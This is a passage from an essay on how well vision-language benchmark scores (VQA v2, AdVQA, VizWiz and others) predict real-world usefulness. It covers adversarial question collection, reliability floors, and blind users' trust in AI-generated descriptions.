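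A figure that compares systems should show their outputs on the same randomly chosen pictures. For a larger comparison, people can judge the outputs blind, as the THUMB raters did. *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback* (2019) had three professional raters compare two unlabelled captions for each picture, in random left-right order, and reported the results with confidence intervals.

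Asking people to compare captions on randomly chosen images can show how close two systems are. For *Good News, Everyone!* (2019), a paper on captions for news photographs, 20 people compared two systems on 106 such images. The new system won 53% of the comparisons. If all 2,101 responses were independent, the margin of error would be about two points. But each image received about 20 responses, and if people always agreed about an image, the margin would be nearly ten points. The lead may therefore be due to chance, even though the researchers could easily have filled a figure with the new system's clear wins.

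Teams can also release all their outputs, which lets readers draw their own samples. They can do this even when the test answers are private, because a system's captions do not reveal the reference captions.

A team can show where a system fails by sorting a random sample of its errors by type and printing the counts with an example of each. If 30 of 200 sampled errors are counting mistakes, such mistakes make up 15% of all errors, plus or minus about five points. A type of mistake that never appears in 100 random outputs could still affect up to about 3% of all outputs.

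## What a benchmark record says about ability in use

The last premise of a record claim is that the ability carries over from the benchmark's pictures, questions and instructions to the situations where people would use the system. Psychologists faced the same problem when they tried to measure personality, which nobody can observe directly. They say a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what its makers claim it measures.

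A high score on COCO or VQA may lead readers to infer three things about a system:

1. It will do as well on the same task with new pictures of the same kind.
2. It will also do well on harder or different pictures and questions.
3. It will be useful to a person.

Results on a private, well-kept test set support conclusions about new pictures of the same kind, and the order of the models hardly changed when Recht and colleagues tested them on fresh ImageNet images. Conclusions about different kinds of pictures or about usefulness need evidence from outside the benchmark. For instance, workers who could see the picture wrote VQA's questions to try to stump a robot, whereas blind people ask about a picture because they can't see it.

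Benchmark makers often provide no evidence that their tests measure what they claim to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, including some with pictures. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of this property, called construct validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, since pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

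### Questions written to defeat a system

In 2021, Sheng and colleagues tested the second inference by asking Mechanical Turk workers to find questions about COCO images that MoViE+MCAN, the winner of the 2020 VQA challenge, would get wrong. Workers saw each answer immediately and could try again. Other workers checked that the question was valid and that the system's answer was wrong, and ten people then supplied the official answers. Workers needed about five attempts and four minutes on average to find a successful question. The resulting benchmark, AdVQA, has 28,522 questions.

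| System | VQA v2 test-dev | AdVQA test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.78 | 91.18 |
| MoViE+MCAN, the copy under attack | 73.56 | 10.33 |
| MoViE+MCAN, another seed | 71.36 | 26.64 |
| UNITER, large | 73.57 | 26.94 |
| VisualBERT | 70.37 | 28.70 |
| M4C, which can read text in pictures | 67.66 | 33.52 |
| Most common answer for each type of question | not given | 27.39 |

People agreed with one another more often on the new questions than on the old ones, so the new questions were not obscure. But the attacked copy's score of 10.33 is weak evidence of its ability, because the benchmark contains only questions that this copy had got wrong. The copy with another seed scored 16 points higher, so the quirks of one trained model account for much of the fall. More worrying, systems that nobody had attacked did no better, or only slightly better, than a program that gives the most common answer for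 each type of question.

Counting all 75,669 questions that workers asked gives a fairer estimate of how well the attacked copy handles hostile users. The workers accepted its answers to about 56% of these questions. This figure isn't strictly comparable with a VQA score, but it suggests that the copy is only moderately weak against such users.

The ranking changed too. Across the eleven systems that used both picture and question and were trained on VQA v2, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was about −0.5. With so few systems, this could be chance. The collection method also encourages a reversal, because it discards questions that a strong system can answer, which lowers the scores of other systems with similar strengths.

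Li, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial VQA*, made a similar benchmark with pictures from outside COCO, including web photographs and film stills. For each question, workers were given one of three models at random, and they needed fewer than two attempts on average to make it answer wrongly. The large version of UNITER scored 73.82 on VQA v2 and 20.55 on the new questions. The 2018 attention system, which was not one of the three models, scored 67.60 and 19.71. UNITER's lead was therefore about six points on VQA v2 but less than one point on the new questions.

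Adding the benchmark's 142,000 training questions to UNITER's training data raised its score only to 24.78, so the weakness was hard to fix with more training. Li and colleagues recommend reporting their benchmark alongside VQA v2 rather than in place of it. This is sensible because a test made up of successful attacks can show what kinds of mistakes a system makes, but not how often it makes them in ordinary use.

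### Photographs taken by blind people

VizWiz began as a phone service that let blind people photograph something, ask a question about it and get an answer from a sighted person. Researchers later turned such photographs and questions into benchmarks. The photographs are often blurred, dark or badly framed, and the questions came from people who wanted to know the answers.

Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025), in *FRAMES-VQA*, measured how far training on VQA v2 helps with VizWiz and other tests. They used PaliGemma, an open Google model with 3 billion parameters, and scored it before and after fine-tuning on VQA v2's training questions:

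| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 validation | 54.42 | 86.29 |
| AdVQA | 30.46 | 49.82 |
| OK-VQA (needs outside knowledge) | 28.60 | 48.30 |
| TextVQA (needs reading) | 14.86 | 42.08 |
| VizWiz | 16.84 | 22.92 |

After fine-tuning, the model scored 63 points lower on VizWiz than on VQA v2. Part of this gap probably comes from the benchmarks' different conventions. Many VizWiz photographs don't contain the answer. The official answer is then "unanswerable", which a model trained on VQA v2 has little reason to give. This would still be a problem for users, because the model would guess instead of asking for a better photograph.

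A lead on VQA v2 can also disappear on VizWiz. *BLaVe-CoT* (2025) compares systems using a score that combines how many of a system's answers are valid with how many valid answers it finds. On VQA v2, BLIP-2 scored 87.50 and the older ViLT about 84.8, but on VizWiz, ViLT led by 77.20 to 71.74. *BLaVe-CoT* attributes this to the close resemblance between BLIP-2's pretraining data and VQA v2, which is plausible but untested. These VizWiz scores are much higher than those in Huang and colleagues' study, but the scoring rules differ, so only the order of the systems is informative.

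Small models also have trouble finding the evidence for an answer in these photographs. *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-VL-3B was asked to mark the relevant area, its average overlap with the area people had marked was 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match.

The shape of an object can matter as much as the quality of the photograph. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test by Granquist and colleagues, in which two reading aids for blind people read 100% of the words in printed material such as magazines but only 13% of those on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. A user could not have predicted the result for pill bottles from a test on flat pages alone.

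### The ceiling and the floor

Current models do far better than those of 2021 on questions that people find easy. But a benchmark score is usually an average over single attempts, and a user may need the right answer every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a model's ceiling, the questions it answers correctly at least once in several attempts, from its floor, the questions it answers correctly on every attempt.

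Kelly and colleagues' benchmark has 544 questions, 316 of them with pictures. Typical tasks are counting the mugs without steam or naming the colours of letters in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. They kept an original only if at least three of four people had solved it without tools.

Each model answered every question six times. If it was right c times, the chances for four attempts drawn from the six are

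ceiling = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)

floor = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose a model is right five times out of six. Its single-attempt score is 83%. Any four attempts include a success, so its ceiling is 100%. Only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the failure, so its floor is 33%.

The strictest measure, the family floor, multiplies the floors of the four questions in a family. It gives the chance that all 16 answers are right. Results for seven of the 18 models were:

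| Model | Single attempt | Family floor | Family floor, mathematics and procedures | Family floor, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
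| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 75.2 | 51.5 |

The top five models scored 96 to 98% on single attempts and averaged 85.8% on the family floor. Each of them got at least one answer right in every family, so their failures rarely came from being completely unable to do the task.

Models with similar single-attempt scores can differ greatly in reliability. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on the family floor. Some widening is inevitable because the floor counts one mistake in 16 as failure. If GPT-6 Astra's errors were spread at random, its floor would be about 59% (0.968¹⁶). Its actual floor is higher, at 83.4%, because its errors are concentrated in a few questions. A user who asks one of those questions may get a wrong answer however many times they repeat it.

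Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). The model Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, but a second judge from another company attributed almost the same share, 72%, to visual perception. Since 58% of the questions have pictures, many errors would involve pictures even if pictures were no harder than text.

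The effect of extra reasoning is better evidence that perception is a separate problem. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family floor from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

These figures do not describe everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of the models they used for selection had failed it, and most of the pictures came from an image generator. Everyday questions might well be easier. The description "easy for people" also needs qualifying, because individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, a lower score than the best models achieved. Nobody tested whether people would answer all the variants correctly several times in a row.

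The gap between models and people is much wider on other pictures. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine local cues into an overall shape. Seven people averaged 66.43%. Every model scored 8.16% or less on at least half of the 12 families of pictures. The best model still beat the human average on one family, by 88.24% to 71.43%, so a model's success on some pictures was a poor guide to the rest, even within one narrow kind of test.

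### A guessing game with human partners

Few studies have tested the third inference directly, by comparing how much two systems help people. *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) did so with a game. A system called ALICE sees a secret COCO picture. A person reads a short caption of it, asks ALICE nine questions, and then guesses from a set of similar pictures until they find the right one. The team is scored on how few guesses the person needs.

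The researchers compared two versions of ALICE, one that had learned to imitate people's answers in conversations about pictures and one that was then trained further by playing with an AI questioner. In earlier work with about 10,000 pictures, AI pairs ranked the secret picture around 1,000th before the further training and around 500th after it.

The improvement did not appear with human partners. People needed 6.86 guesses on average with the first version and 7.19 with the version with more training, a difference well within chance (p = 0.44). They also rated the two about equally on accuracy, understanding and four other qualities. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that progress when AIs work with each other does not seem to predict progress with people.

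Their own control results weaken that conclusion. They also had AI questioners play on the same sets of pictures:

| Questioner | ALICE, imitation only | ALICE, further training |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| AI, imitation only | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| AI, further training | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Even with AI partners, replacing ALICE made almost no difference here, while improving the questioner saved 0.6 to 0.9 guesses. The earlier gain may have come mainly from better questions, which would not help when a person asks the questions instead. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. With human partners, the published margins give a 95% interval for the difference between the two versions of roughly 0.4 guesses in favour of the further training to 1.1 against it. This includes the 0.3 guesses that the further training saved with the weaker AI questioner.

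The game is still a good model for testing a record claim. It measures what the person achieves, and it shows that a team's score can improve because of a part the user will never have.

### Blind people's trust in descriptions and answers

A wrong caption does the most harm when the reader can't check it. In 2017, MacLeod and colleagues found that blind people tended to trust automatic captions even when the captions were wrong. Captions have become much more accurate since then, but misplaced trust in them is still a problem.

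Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people a phone app based on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The app described each photograph in one sentence, and users could then ask questions about it. The researchers checked the 551 descriptions and the answers to 626 questions against the photographs.

Of the descriptions, 91.8% contained no invented details. In an earlier diary study, the same research group had tested an app with an older captioning model, and only 32% of its 316 descriptions had received the top score for accuracy. These figures are not directly comparable, because the older study required a description to match what a person would say, while the newer one checked only for false details. But average satisfaction, which both studies measured on a five-point scale, also rose from 2.76 to 4.13. During the years of record claims, captioning had therefore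 improved in ways that users noticed.

The app was much less reliable on follow-up questions, answering 22.2% incorrectly and declining to answer another 10.8%. When users asked about text or graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained something false, such as a wrong address, cooking time or medication dose. People often asked questions because they needed a specific detail, but a good score for one-sentence descriptions, which is roughly what COCO measures, was a poor guide to the accuracy of these answers.

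Users rarely noticed the errors. They rated the information 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness and gave one of the two lowest ratings in only 26 of 446 completed entries. Low ratings typically followed errors that users could detect, for instance by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. One participant discovered that the app had misread an airline seat number only because the error caused confusion during boarding.

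All the participants had used such apps before, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the answers alone. Newcomers might be more trusting. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but fewer mistakes could make users less likely to check the answers. A benchmark score cannot show which effect is larger, because it does not measure whether users would catch the errors.

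### How far a lead on one test predicts a lead on another

If several benchmarks measure the same ability, systems that do well on one should do well on the others. Researchers call this convergent validity. They also look for discriminant validity, which requires weaker correlations with tests of other abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the two as the core of the original idea of construct validity. Without discriminant validity, a high correlation may mean only that larger, better-trained models do better at everything.

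The strongest evidence in favour of VQA v2 comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning PaliGemma on it raised the model's score on all nine of the other tests they used, including AdVQA and VizWiz. Training for this benchmark therefore taught the model something useful elsewhere, though the gain on VizWiz was only six points.

They also compared the original model and six versions they had adapted in different ways. Based on their published averages, these seven versions rank in the same order on VQA v2 as on the six tests closest to it. On the three more distant tests (TextVQA, VizWiz and OK-VQA), the rank correlation with VQA v2 falls to 0.64. Most of the closer tests reuse VQA v2's pictures or questions, which makes the perfect match on them less impressive.

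Rankings of current models can also survive a change of test when the gaps are large. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results for 24 visual tasks, such as jigsaws and folding, each with a standard version and one that departs from the usual pattern:

| Model | Standard version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.6 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3 | 48.7 |

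Two weaker models scored around 30% on the standard version and below 15% on the changed one. The top three stayed in the same order, and the gap between first and third grew from 21 to 32 points. On these tasks, the standard scores were enough to pick out the best model, but they overstated how well every model would do on unfamiliar material.

A narrow lead is a weaker guide. BLIP-2 led ViLT by 2.7 points on VQA v2 but trailed it on VizWiz. Similarly, SPD had the highest VQA v2 score of Huang and colleagues' methods, 87.39 compared with 81.77 for FTP, but FTP scored 5.6 points higher than SPD on TextVQA and 2.6 points higher on VizWiz. A developer building an app to read labels for blind people would have chosen the wrong method by following the VQA v2 record.
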